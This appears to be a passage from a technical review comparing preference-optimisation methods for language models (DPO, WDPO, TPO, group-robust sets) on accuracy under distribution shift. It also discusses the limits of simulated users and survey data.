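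On Qwen without a shift, the group ball and WDPO each lowered average accuracy by 2 points compared with DPO. WDPO raised the worst group's score by about 6 points, but the group ball didn't improve it. On Llama, WDPO did worse than DPO on all four measures, while the group ball did slightly better on all four. The worst-group scores often varied by 1 or 2 points between training runs, so the group ball's differences from DPO on that measure could be due to chance. The experiment gives no general reason to prefer either kind of set.

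TPO did best throughout the table, including on unshifted data. On the larger Llama-3.2-3B, its average accuracy was 5.3 points above DPO's without a shift and 5.2 points above it across the four kinds of shift. Because the gain was just as large without a shift, protection against shift can't explain it. TPO may have regularised training better. It also had more settings to tune, and Jian and Yang's listed search ranges allow 640 combinations.

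The six groups are clusters of similar texts, and the same simulated judge labelled all of them. The worst-group score therefore measures performance on the hardest kind of text rather than performance for the worst-served people.

The ranking of methods can also change with the training data. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2-1B followed instructions better when trained with WDPO than with DPO. Jian and Yang trained the same model on different prompts and found the reverse on the same leaderboard, where WDPO scored 47.9% and DPO scored 51.3%.

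### Simulated users

Most of these experiments simulate users with reward models, scoring rules or prompted language models. Simulation lets researchers know each user's true reward and create a shift of any size, which they can't do with people.

Simulated disagreements are usually simpler than real ones. In Jian and Yang's data, preferences varied along a single dimension, from fear to anger. They trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses to each prompt and dropped pairs whose scores were nearly equal, so the training data contained no close decisions and no inconsistent choices. Real annotators get tired, change their minds and disagree about things that no one thought to list, and these tests don't show how well a method works under these conditions.

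Ramesh and colleagues used real survey answers, but only as national percentages. Such data can show which country the policy serves worst, but not how well it serves the tenth of users it serves worst, because they don't include individual people's answers.
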